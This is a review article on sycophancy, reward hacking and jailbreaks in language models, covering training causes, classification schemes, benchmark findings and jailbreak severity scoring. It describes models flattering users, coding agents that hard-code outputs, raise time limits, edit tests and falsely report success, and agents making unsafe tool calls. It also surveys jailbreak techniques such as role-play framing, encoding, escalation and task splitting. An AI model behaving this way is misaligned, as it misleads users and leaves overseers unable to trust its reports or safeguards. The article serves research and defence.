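# The evidence on sycophancy, reward hacking and jailbreaks in deployed language models

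## What the three behaviours are and how models come to show them

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The public uses these models through products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and businesses also use them to write software, answer customers and search records. Sycophancy, reward hacking and jailbreaks differ from failures caused by ignorance, because the model often has the knowledge or skill it needs but uses it wrongly.

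Sycophancy is when a model favours the user's views, feelings or self-image more than the evidence or the user's interest warrants. For example, a chatbot might agree with a student who says the capital of Australia must be Sydney, although it answers Canberra when the user doesn't suggest an answer. Reward hacking is when a model scores well on the measure used to judge a task without doing what the measure is meant to track. A coding assistant asked to repair a function that fails its tests might leave the function broken and edit the tests until they pass. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to get into a neighbour's wifi, then explain it when the user claims to be a novelist who needs a realistic scene.

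None of these definitions depends on what the model intends. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly says that a model that cheats in an evaluation by exploiting a loophole spoils the measurement, whether or not it understood that its solution broke an unwritten rule.

### From raw text to released product

Developers build a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed a neural network text from across the internet and adjust it over weeks or months to predict the next fragment. The resulting base model holds most of the finished product's knowledge, including any dangerous material the developer failed to filter out, but it continues text more readily than it answers questions and does not consistently refuse requests. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) links the success of later reinforcement learning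 to whether the base model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability. Presumably the same is true of undesired behaviour, so training can strengthen flattery or test-tampering only if the model already produces some of it.

Next the developer fine-tunes the base model on example answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes using a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. The model learns the form of a helpful reply from these examples, and may also learn the writers' habits. This stage also makes the later ones possible. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training practice, describes a model whose search queries were so malformed that every attempt failed the format check and earned the same reward. Because no attempt scored higher than another, reinforcement learning could not improve the model until fine-tuning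 on a few hundred well-formed examples enabled some attempts to pass.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, bases the scores on human judgement. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. They cannot rate every answer that training will produce, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted odds that a rater will prefer one answer to the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which is usually used for this, an answer that scores one point higher is predicted to be preferred about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that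 score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Some developers replace the raters with another AI model, and direct preference optimisation learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model.

RLHF can encourage sycophancy because people tend to like agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high-reward answers, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a user states a false belief and the base model agrees 30% of the time. If every agreeing answer gets one point more reward than every correcting answer, and β is 1, agreement rises to about 54%. If the base model agreed only 1% of the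 time, the same training would raise that to just under 3%, so training adds little sycophancy when the base model almost always corrects the user. If corrections get more reward than agreement, the same training makes the model less sycophantic.

The effect on sycophancy then depends on which kind of answer the reward model favours. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's wrong guess or a challenge to the model's first reply, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. When they scored these with publicly available reward models, the agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When they sampled several new answers and kept only the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on those prompts and fell on the others. The scored answers were somewhat artificial, because the researchers had instructed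 a model to agree or to correct, and the reward models behind commercial products are not open to this kind of test. Even so, the result counts against the common shorthand that RLHF makes models sycophantic. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, also interprets the result as showing that the direction of the effect depends on bias in the comparison data.

The bias can come from users as well as hired raters. OpenAI has trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users, and it thinks this feedback probably added to the flattery in a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

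For mathematics, programming and other work with checkable results, developers replace opinion with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer matches the known one or the program passes its tests. The RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that models with a great deal of this training still get large amounts of RLHF, though according to *What Broke & Why* developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent work. (An agent is a language model that acts in several steps with tools, for example by editing files and running code.) Flattery can't improve the score on a unit test, but the test checks only the result. A program that solves the problem and a program that just contains a list of the expected outputs can pass the same tests and earn the same reward. Models learn reward hacking mainly through this kind of training. As Rogero (2026) points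 out in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, training strengthens whatever scored well, including successful cheating.

Refusal training mostly happens within these stages. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes the basic form as fine-tuning on demonstrations of refusal, and developers can also reward safe answers later. Outsiders can seldom see how much each step contributes. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an exception, a model whose makers published every stage, checkpoint and dataset, and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measures refusal at twelve of those checkpoints. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that models should decline, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. Fine-tuning on example answers cut that to 3.0%. Preference optimisation raised the rate again,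 and it was 3.9% after a final round of reinforcement learning. A branch of the same model that reasons at length before answering ended at 7.6%, but the two branches also differ in their training data, so reasoning may not be the cause. In versions trained with reinforcement learning but without the earlier steps, the rate ranged from 10.3% to 55.7%, depending on what the training rewarded.

This model learned to refuse almost entirely by imitating examples, and later training for other goals undid a little of that. Jailbreaks exploit this reliance on examples. The model still has its knowledge from pretraining, and fine-tuning has taught it to decline requests like the ones in its examples, so a request that looks different enough may get through.

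At release, the developer adds layers around the model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the product places before each conversation, usually hidden from the user. Developers can change it without retraining the model, which makes it a convenient first remedy for sycophancy. Safety classifiers are separate models that read inputs or outputs and block those they flag as dangerous. These filters, the model's trained refusals and checks on accounts together make up a product's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this layered approach defence-in-depth, since a filter may still block a disguised request that gets past the model's own refusals.

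### Proxies and attackers

Sycophancy and reward hacking have the same underlying cause. Developers can't directly measure what people want from a model, so they optimise a measurable proxy. Rogero lists the common ones: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing tests for working code. A proxy can track the real aim well enough until training optimises it heavily, and then the model starts to produce answers that score well for the wrong reasons. Economists and AI researchers call this Goodhart's law. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the gap as Δ = r* − r̃, the true value of an answer minus its proxy score. In their account, reward hacking happens when training shifts a model towards answers with a high r̃ and a worse r*. They treat long-windedness, sycophancy, invented reasoning and tampering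 with tests as different ways of exploiting this gap.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a single number can work well as a proxy if it ranks the answers in the right order. Harm requires both an error in the score and a search strong enough to find it, and the search can be as simple as repeatedly keeping the high scorers. In a harmless case that Rogero recounts, OpenAI built a reward model to give its AI a "nerdy" personality, and answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins happened to score higher. The trained models began mentioning goblins, their outputs went into the fine-tuning data for new models, and the habit spread.

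Wang, Tian and colleagues class sycophancy as reward hacking of human approval, and for most purposes the label works. But when a coding assistant rewrites its tests, a better check would have caught it, whereas a reward model that favours agreement may be predicting the raters' preferences quite accurately. Shapira and colleagues place the fault in those preferences rather than in the modelling of them. Calling this a hack makes sense if the developer wanted good advice and used approval as a stand-in for it, but less sense if the developer wanted to please users. Developers can fix a test by closing the loophole, but biased approval calls for different raters, different questions to them, or a correction to the reward.

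Jailbreaks differ from the other two behaviours because they require someone who is trying to break the model. A sycophantic answer or a doctored test can occur in an ordinary session with a user who wants neither. Research on jailbreaks therefore borrows from computer security, and NIST (2025) sorts attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Failure rates also mean something different for jailbreaks, because the attack success rate (the share of attempts or of forbidden requests on which an attack works) depends on the attacker's skill and patience as much as on the model.

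### One model, several products

Most published tests reach a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets software send text to the model and get text back, while most of the public uses an app or a website. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts by both routes to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Scores were 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. The largest gap was on sycophancy, where the model judges a personal conflict and then a version with the moral roles reversed, and siding with the narrator both times counts against it. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API than in the chat product. Adding publicly circulated system prompts barely changed the average gap in scores, from 6.5 points to 6.4 on the five systems for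 which such prompts existed. The team could not confirm that both routes led to exactly the same model, so a difference in models may explain some of the gap.

The gap doesn't always run in that direction, so no fixed correction can turn an API result into a result about the product. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues held 56 long conversations in which a simulated user voiced delusions or conspiracy theories to two older ChatGPT models. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour, including sycophancy, through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 was slightly worse in the app. When the team retested one API endpoint two months later, its behaviour had reversed. Two research assistants graded the replies alongside a judge model (a language model used to grade answers), and each assistant agreed more closely with the judge than with the other assistant.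 *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports a larger difference for Grok 4.1 Fast, which consistently scored a pseudo-scientific claim at 75 through the API but at zero in thirteen of fifteen runs on the web.

A model with tools can attempt a forbidden action and then refuse the harmful request in its final text. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models of the time mock tools in regulated fields such as medicine and finance, and all six sometimes did this. There were 219 such cases even under a system prompt that told the model to check for authorisation first. Changing the system prompt's wording shifted the share of safe runs by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and by 57 in the most sensitive.

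Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found the same weakness in five openly available models without any jailbreak-style pressure. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, 10 to 52%, depending on the model, led to an unsafe tool call once tools were available. The requests in the tool setting also named the tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. The 10% figure makes Command R look safer than it was, because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

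### Kinds of evidence

Researchers approach the three behaviours from several sides, and each kind of study suits a different question.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Scripted tests of sycophancy | Does the model's answer shift when the user offers an opinion or a flattering account? |
| Agent tests with held-out tests, which the model cannot see while working | Did the agent do the task, or only satisfy the visible check? |
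| Jailbreak benchmarks and red teaming (attacking a system on purpose, with permission) | How much effort does it take to get past the safeguards? |
| Experiments on people | What do sycophantic answers do to those who receive them? |
| Training experiments | Which training choices produce or reduce a behaviour? |
| Measurements inside the model | Which internal signals go with a behaviour, and does changing them change it? |
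| Studies of real conversations and agent sessions | How often does a behaviour occur in ordinary use? |
| Case reports | How did one particular failure come about? |
| System cards (developers' safety reports on new models) and outside assessments | How does a new model behave around the time of release? |

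## How researchers classify sycophancy and reward hacking

Studies of sycophancy can disagree because they count different behaviours as sycophancy. Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, a benchmark in which users dispute factual answers, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which uses requests for personal advice. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) cite this reversal in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* to argue that the term covers several related behaviours, and that findings about one may not hold for the others.

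To map the types of sycophancy, one group of researchers collected 70 papers from 2023 to 2026 that applied the term to a model and defined it, tested for it or gave clear examples. They sorted the behaviours first by whether the model favours the user's position (a claim, opinion or value) or the user as a person. They also sorted them by whether the model does this explicitly, as in open agreement or praise, or implicitly, through framing, omission or tone. They then split positions into checkable and subjective ones, and the personal side into traits and emotions, which gives eight categories.

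| What the model favours | Explicit form | Papers | Implicit form | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A checkable position | Contradicts the right answer to side with the user's error | 44 | Carries on without correcting a false premise | 11 |
| A subjective position | Adopts or endorses the user's opinion or moral stance | 30 | Leans towards it through selective evidence, hedging or missing alternatives | 16 |
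| The user's traits | Praises the user's ability, character or work | 12 | Shows deference or lowers its standards | 1 |
| The user's emotions | Endorses the user's feelings, warranted or not | 11 | Puts comfort first, for example by avoiding unwelcome feedback | 5 |

A paper could go into several cells, so the counts add up to more than 70. Two members of the team classified every paper separately and agreed on 88.3% of the decisions. That figure is inflated because most papers belong in only a few cells, so two coders will often agree that a paper doesn't belong in a cell. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a third coder for the disagreements and settled the remaining ones by discussion.

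Most research covers the behaviours that are easiest to test. A script can count how often a model gives the right answer and then drops it when the user objects. It's much harder to show that a tutoring chatbot has quietly marked a weaker student's essay by a lower standard. The only paper in that cell is a conceptual paper by Du and colleagues that covers all eight cells, so by the team's own classification, none of the 70 papers tests for this behaviour.

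### Older schemes

Earlier researchers mostly named the types of sycophancy that their own tests could measure. Sharma and colleagues (2024) distinguished three types. In answer sycophancy, the model changes its answer to suit the user's beliefs. In feedback sycophancy, it judges a poem or an argument more kindly if the user likes it. In mimicry sycophancy, it repeats the user's mistake. Cheng and colleagues built ELEPHANT to measure social sycophancy, which concerns the user's self-image or conduct and often can't be checked against a factual answer. They distinguished four forms: validating the user's feelings, being indirect, accepting the user's framing of a problem, and endorsing the user's conduct as moral.

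In Ye and colleagues' classification, the two lists overlap in only one cell, explicit agreement with a subjective position. Together they cover every cell except the one for deference and lowered standards.

SycEval adds a distinction between progressive and regressive sycophancy, but Ye and colleagues contradict themselves in describing it. Their main text describes the progressive kind as agreeing with a user's wrong objection, while their appendix describes it as agreement that leads to the right answer. It is also unclear whether a model that moves from a wrong answer to a right one only because the user pushed is being sycophantic or making a welcome correction. When Ye and colleagues put this case to experts, the average rating was almost exactly neutral.

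### What experts count as sycophancy

That question was part of a survey of 106 researchers, 47 of whom had written papers in the review. The respondents rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, and 88.7% agreed that preference training is its main cause. The second claim is stronger than Shapira and colleagues' results support.

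The experts agreed much less about which behaviours count. Giving up a correct answer under pushback had the highest average score, 2.13. Selecting information to support the user's opinion scored 1.75 and unwarranted praise 1.74. Omitting feedback that might hurt the user's feelings scored only 0.39, deferential language 0.21, and mirroring the user's style −0.27. Averaging over all 106 experts made the scores very stable, but any one expert's ratings were a poor guide to another's. The reliability of a single rater was 0.18, where 1 would mean full agreement.

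Ye and colleagues found that these ratings were almost the same for explicit and implicit behaviours concerning the user's position (1.13 and 1.20). For behaviours concerning the user as a person, explicit ones averaged 1.15 and implicit ones 0.14. They conclude that experts recognise sycophancy towards the person only when it is overt.

The wording of the items may explain part of that gap. The two overt items with the highest scores described "unwarranted" praise and affirming feelings whether or not this was appropriate. Most of the subtle items described deference, a matching style or a positive tone without suggesting that these were wrong. The overt item about expressing excitement at engaging with the user also lacked such a qualifier, and it scored −0.16. The experts may have been responding to whether a behaviour was justified as much as to how openly the model displayed it.

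### A rule to apply before the labels

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, make that judgement part of the definition. Under their rule a reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions:

1. The user gives a cue, meaning a stated or implied belief, preference, assumption or view of themselves.
2. The reply moves towards that cue. Politeness or a friendly tone isn't enough.
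3. The move damages what they call epistemic integrity. The reply becomes less accurate, say, or more certain than it should be, or it leaves a premise unexamined, a correction unmade or a relevant alternative out.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, which involves no flattery, a user says that everyone at a meeting disliked their idea, that they could tell, and that they don't want fake reassurance. The chatbot replies that the user probably judged the reaction correctly and should avoid pushing the idea again. Li and colleagues intend this as a clear case of sycophancy, because the reply treats a guess as established and advises the user to act on it. In another example, a user embarrassed by a presentation asks for reassurance and honesty. The chatbot sympathises and suggests finding one or two moments to improve. This reply also accommodates the user, but it is still a fair assessment,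 so it doesn't meet the third condition.

Only cases that pass the rule are classified by target, mechanism and severity. The target is a factual claim, a judgement or an emotional state (a division taken from Du and colleagues). The mechanism is outright agreement, building on a flawed premise, excessive validation, or changing position under pressure. Severity ranges from low to high and combines the damage to the user's understanding with the real-world stakes.

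Li and colleagues tried the rule on 48 invented conversations with three annotators, two of whom had co-written the paper. Agreement on the final verdict was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed least (0.46) on whether the user had given a cue, though that looks like the easiest of the three conditions to judge. The pilot didn't test the labels for target, mechanism and severity.

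The second condition is also hard to check in practice. A single reply doesn't reveal a shift, since the model might have written the same thing to a user with no opinion. For comparison, the team wrote versions of some prompts with the cue removed or reversed, but someone grading real conversations would usually have only one reply.

Li and colleagues discuss three objections to the whole approach. Some researchers would rather define sycophancy by factual accuracy, which is easier to reproduce. Li and colleagues accept that accuracy matters but say a definition based on it misses replies that leave an assumption unchallenged. Another objection is that the standard should depend on the setting, because a tutor and a source of emotional support have different jobs. Li and colleagues reply that the three conditions can stay fixed while the standard for the third varies by field.

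The remaining objection is that a strict definition excludes praise and validation before anyone has established what they do. Li and colleagues answer that including them would make the term too loose to explain anything. That is a fair worry, but their rule has a gap. If a chatbot repeatedly gives a lonely user accurate compliments to keep them talking, this damages none of the qualities on the list, yet it's doubtful that the chatbot is serving the user's interest.

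Ye and colleagues describe what researchers have studied, without defining which replies count as sycophantic. Their cell for praise therefore covers any positive evaluation of the user's work, deserved or not. Researchers can use the two schemes together, applying the rule to decide whether a reply is sycophantic and the cells to classify it. But a study that counts all validation will report a higher rate than one that counts only replies that do some harm, even on the same conversations.

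The choice of definition may also come to matter in law. SB 1119, a California bill on companion chatbots, as amended in March 2026, defines excessive sycophancy by its likely effect on the user's autonomy, decisions or choices. Ye and colleagues point out that a company can't comply unless someone knows which behaviours have that effect.

### Sorting reward hacks

Research on reward hacking has a similar problem with labels, since each public dataset comes with its own. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, combined eleven of these datasets, 92,761 rows in all, and translated their labels into six categories:

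- Output style gaming, such as padding an answer with words that the scoring rule favours.
- Sycophancy, which they describe as optimising for approval instead of accuracy.
- Evaluation gaming, where the model passes a check without a real solution, for instance by storing the expected outputs or editing a test.
- Environment exploitation, where it interferes with the surroundings of the check, for instance by changing a time limit.
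- Reward tampering, where it rewrites the code that computes its score.
- Deception, where it hides what it did or how it got a result.

Some of these categories differ only slightly. Editing a test counts as evaluation gaming, while patching the program that runs the tests counts as environment exploitation. In one source, an arithmetic game called Countdown-Code, the model deletes a check from the test file, and Quan and colleagues classify this as reward tampering. Converting the sources' labels into these categories also loses information. Some agent sessions from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had several labels, and Quan and colleagues kept only one, chosen by a fixed order of priority.

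They then tested whether language models could spot the hacks. Six models, none among the strongest available in late 2026, read 5,021 examples from six of the datasets and estimated the probability that each was a hack. The best, Qwen 3.5 Flash, gave a random hack a higher probability than a random clean example about 96% of the time and classified 93% of examples correctly. GPT-5 Nano did much worse, wrongly flagging 35% of the clean examples as hacks.

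The averages combine very different results. Four of the detectors classified 88 to 96% of examples correctly on most sources, but only 76 to 83% on the two made up of long agent sessions with tools, where they missed far more of the hacks. Those sessions differ from the rest in length, task and labelling, so it isn't clear which of these makes them hard. The same four detectors were 98 to 100% accurate on reward tampering, but every example in that category came from Countdown-Code, so this is good evidence only that they recognise one trick in one game.

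None of the examples in this test involved sycophancy, which appears only in the multiple-choice part of the collection. The closest thing to a comparison is an experiment in which Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to detect hacks in free-form answers and agent sessions. The model became nearly perfect at this but did slightly worse than chance on the multiple-choice items. Training on the multiple-choice items and testing on the others failed too. A detector that has learned to spot doctored tests therefore may not spot flattery, although the change of format alone could explain the failure.

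*EvalSafetyGap* divides reward hacking differently, by what the model exploits. Its four mechanisms are exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests, manipulating the environment in which code runs, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. As an example of the last, a model rewarded only for passing tests may write code that passes them without cheating but is hard to maintain. Quan and colleagues have no category for this, but they do have one for concealment, which the survey's list omits. The survey also treats sycophancy as a separate topic.

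The survey warns against combining the four mechanisms into a single rate, and the advice seems sound. A model can only edit the tests if it has access to them, so a combined rate would partly measure how many loopholes the researchers left open. The survey recommends reporting this access, the number of runs, how researchers decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

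### Sycophancy as a kind of reward hack

Wang, Tian and colleagues view sycophancy as a hack of human approval, and Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) study a similar kind of hack against reward models in *HARVE*. They built 1,203 pairs, each with one good and one flawed answer, to test which flaws lead a reward model to score the worse answer higher. They sort the flaws into 13 patterns and five groups: false or empty shows of authority, broken reasoning, "sycophantic hacking", answers to the wrong question, and polished writing that hides mistakes. For the 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, two lawyers drafted or revised the good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one at about the same length with a single planted flaw.

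Eight publicly available reward models preferred the good answer in 68 to 84% of all pairs. Within the sycophantic group, one pattern slants the reasoning towards the outcome the user wants. On those pairs, the weakest model preferred the good answer 51% of the time and the strongest 99%. Another pattern removes caveats such as "generally" or "likely", and GRM-Llama-3.2 preferred the bad answer in almost four out of five of these pairs. A third replaces the answer with legal disclaimers.

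Only the bent-reasoning pattern depends on what the user thinks. A chatbot can drop a caveat or hide behind a disclaimer without siding with anyone, and Li and colleagues' rule would count either as sycophantic only if the user had given a cue. A reward model's score for "sycophantic hacking" therefore doesn't directly measure its tendency to reward agreement. The flawed answers were also produced deliberately, so the results don't indicate how often chatbots write such answers.

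Liu and colleagues then edited the final scoring step of each reward model to make it less responsive to the patterns it handled worst. The models' preference for the good answer on those patterns rose by 21.1 percentage points on average. The researchers didn't use the edited models to train a chatbot, so their results don't show whether a chatbot would also improve.

### One reply and one coding session

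Two invented cases help to compare the schemes. In the first, a user tells a chatbot that they are quitting their job next week to sell candles online. They take the £400 they made at a market stall last month as proof of demand, and they say their sister, who wants them to wait, is just being negative. The chatbot calls the user brave, agrees about the sister and writes a launch plan. It doesn't mention that one month at a stall is weak evidence or ask about savings.

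In the second, a company asks a coding agent to speed up its invoice export. A test runs the export on three sample files and fails if any takes more than ten seconds. The agent stores the correct outputs for the two smaller files in the code, raises the time limit so the large file passes, and reports that it has optimised the export.

| Scheme | Candle business | Invoice export |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Three cells: explicit agreement about the sister, an uncorrected premise about demand, praise of the user's traits | No cell, because the agent isn't favouring the user's views or feelings |
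| Sharma and colleagues' three types | Closest to mimicry, since the reply repeats the user's error | None |
| Cheng and colleagues' four forms | Accepting the user's framing, and arguably validation | None |
| Li and colleagues | Meets all three conditions. The target is a judgement, the main mechanism is building on a flawed premise, and the severity is at least medium | Not sycophantic, because the user gave no cue |
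| Quan and colleagues | Sycophancy | Evaluation gaming, environment exploitation and deception |
| *EvalSafetyGap* | Exploiting a learned reward, but only if training rewarded such replies | Exploiting visible tests and manipulating the environment |
| Liu and colleagues | Reasoning bent towards the user, if a reward model prefers it to a more careful reply | No category for actions with tools. The final report might count as a confident error |

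The two main sycophancy schemes would disagree about a slightly different reply. Suppose the chatbot still calls the user brave, but then explains that £400 in one month proves little and suggests keeping the job until online sales pick up. Ye and colleagues would still place the compliment in their category for praise, but Li and colleagues would find no sycophancy because the user comes away with a sound assessment.

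The coding session is hard to classify because the agent did three things and Quan and colleagues give each row of their collection only one category. An engineer repairing the test would want to know about the stored outputs and the time limit. A manager deciding whether to believe the agent's next report would care more about the false claim at the end, which does not fit any of the mechanisms in *EvalSafetyGap*.

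Some behaviour fits both sides of the table. In a 2026 study that Ye and colleagues reviewed, Asher and colleagues had coding agents analyse political-science data and pressed them for statistically significant results. The agents mostly resisted ordinary pressure, but one prompt that presented the request as a way of reporting uncertainty led them to search through different analyses for a significant result. Asher and colleagues call this "statistical sycophancy", and Ye and colleagues classify it as sycophancy. It would fit equally well under evaluation gaming, which includes manipulating a metric, because the significant result is both what the user wants to hear and the score the agent is trying to reach.

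## How researchers classify jailbreaks and rate their severity

Researchers can sort jailbreaks by the attacker's technique, the model weakness that lets it work, or the harm it makes possible. Much of the work on weaknesses starts from *Jailbroken*, a 2023 paper by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt that proposed two causes for them.

They called the first one "competing objectives". Developers train a model both to help and to refuse harmful requests, and some requests make these aims conflict. For example, a user might claim to be a novelist and ask for a realistic scene about getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model should decline to give the instructions, but its training usually rewarded it for helping with stories. If the training to help has the stronger effect, the model gives the instructions.

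The second cause is mismatched generalisation, where safety training covers less than the model can understand. Pretraining text contains many languages, programming code and ciphers, but the refusal examples in safety training cover far fewer of them.

In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2026) link these causes to regions of the training data. They assume that any answer could get separate scores from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and harmfulness. The largest region is all the pretraining data. Two smaller regions come from the preference data, one of helpful answers and one of harmful answers. Objectives compete where the two smaller regions overlap, because an answer there is both helpful and harmful. Mismatched generalisation affects the pretraining text that the preference data does not cover.

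The map also shows a third weakness, lack of robustness. Some parts of the harmful region have training examples, but too few, so small changes to a request can get past the model's refusals. A fourth category, mixed attacks, covers techniques that combine at least two of the others.

The second and third weaknesses are hard to tell apart in practice, because one is a region with no safety examples, the other is a region with too few, and outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data to check which applies. Peláez-González and colleagues describe the original two causes as a prominent hypothesis and say the reasons for particular failures remain poorly understood. A label such as "competing objectives" is therefore a proposed explanation, and a successful jailbreak doesn't confirm it.

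### The main classes of technique

Most published techniques belong to one or more of eight classes. Several descriptions below draw on *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey whose latest version covers 272 studies.

- Role-play and fiction put the request inside a story or ask the model to speak as a character. They exploit the model's training to follow such instructions, which competes with refusal. Hong and colleagues group stories with academic framing and hypothetical questions, since all of these hide the purpose of the request.
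- Persuasion uses reasons, claims of authority or appeals to sympathy, much as someone would with a reluctant official. The model learned from text written by people, in which such appeals often succeed.
- Disguise by encoding or rare language exploits mismatched generalisation. It can also defeat a filter that looks for suspicious words, because the model can interpret text that the filter can't.
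- Gradual escalation spreads an attack over many turns. In one version every message looks harmless on its own, and in another each message goes a little further than the last. Both exploit safeguards that look for a sudden, obviously harmful request.
- Long prompts full of examples exploit in-context learning, a model's ability to adopt a pattern from its input without any retraining. Enough examples of compliance can outweigh the training to refuse.
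- Machine-optimised text comes from software that searches for wording to which the model responds badly. The result may be meaningless to a human reader. Some searches use the model's internal calculations, while others need only its replies.
- Splitting a task divides a forbidden request into parts that look harmless, and the model later combines them. This exploits safeguards that judge each part separately.
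- Non-text inputs, such as images, exploit refusal training that mostly covered text.

Hong and colleagues also include attacks that retrain a model or edit its weights to remove its refusals. These attacks need a copy of the weights and change the model instead of its input, so they aren't jailbreaks in the sense used here.

The techniques available to an attacker depend on their access to the model. A chat model receives one stream of text that contains the system prompt, the user's messages and its own earlier replies. Peláez-González and colleagues explain that companies usually hide the system prompt and prevent users from writing the start of the model's reply. Someone running a downloadable model can edit the whole stream, so the same weakness can be much easier to exploit in a downloadable model than in a hosted product.

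### Schemes built from papers and from attackers

Hong and colleagues built three linked taxonomies, for attacks, defences and model weaknesses. They first sorted the papers with help from GPT-4.1, then reviewed them by hand and revised the categories over several rounds. An attack can have several labels, so a role-play attack in a rare language doesn't have to count as only one or the other, as it would in schemes that record only the main mechanism.

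Zhou, Sun and Meng, in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, cover fewer methods but try harder to explain them. They collected 43 text-based jailbreak methods from 36 papers. Each of the three labelled every method separately, and then they settled their disagreements. Their technical taxonomy lists four weaknesses in models. The first two in the table arise in training, and the other two from how a model processes and produces text.

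| Weakness | How an attack exploits it | Methods, of 43 | Proposed defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution input | The request takes a form that was rare in training | 9 | Safety training in more languages and fields, detection of unusual inputs |
| Implicit pattern | The request fits a common pattern of human behaviour that the model has learned | 34 | Training against role-play and appeals to authority |
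| Attention dilution | Long or distracting text draws the model's attention away from the harmful part | 28 | Dividing the input into segments, monitoring attention |
| Prefix dependency | The model continues an answer it has begun without reconsidering it | 14 | Checks during and after writing |

Zhou and colleagues give 31 of the 43 methods more than one of these labels. Attacks that supply many examples can count under the first three weaknesses at once. The implicit-pattern category is so broad that it includes GCG, a well-known method that generates nonsensical strings, which don't clearly resemble any pattern of human behaviour. The category covers any search for text that triggers a learned response, so it is less useful for choosing a defence than its name suggests.

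A second taxonomy in the same survey describes what an attack requires in practice. It covers whether the attacker makes one attempt or many, whether the prompts read naturally, which models the attacker needs, and whether a language model helps with the attack. Zhou and colleagues compared the two taxonomies and found a correlation of 0.57 between searching for implicit patterns and working over repeated rounds. Part of this correlation is true almost by definition, since a search normally takes more than one attempt.

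The survey's selection rules favour methods that a researcher can automate. Zhou and colleagues required a clear attack procedure and quantitative tests, and a language model writes or grades the attacks in 28 of the 43 methods. Someone who improvises in a chat window until the model complies would seldom produce a paper that met those requirements.

For Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, the evidence came from a red-teaming challenge. They sort the strategies into seven families:

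- impersonation
- persuasion
- privilege escalation
- cognitive overload
- obfuscation
- goal conflict
- data poisoning

The list mixes techniques with causes. Impersonation and obfuscation are things an attacker does, while goal conflict sounds much like competing objectives, which is a cause. Giarrusso and colleagues also merged earlier classifications into the scheme and added cross-references to them, so it isn't independent of the literature. Its main advantage is its source material, which includes 1,364 multi-turn adversarial conversations in Italian. Researchers can use these to study how an attack develops, which they can't do with single prompts. The conversations come from people taking part in a challenge, so they don't show which techniques malicious users prefer.

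A taxonomy can also serve as a checklist for testing. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, plans to implement attacks from every branch of its jailbreak taxonomy, so that its results don't depend on whichever attacks are easiest to collect. It also wants to revise the taxonomy as new strategies appear while keeping it stable enough to compare results over time. These aims partly conflict, because if models do badly on a new branch, their overall scores can fall even though their safeguards haven't weakened.

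### Rating severity

Developers can't use any of these schemes to decide which jailbreak to fix first. How clever a technique is doesn't determine whether it exposes a dangerous capability or produces anything useful to a criminal. Companies have a similar problem with software security flaws, which they commonly rate from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI, takes a similar approach. Its score is

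10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F),

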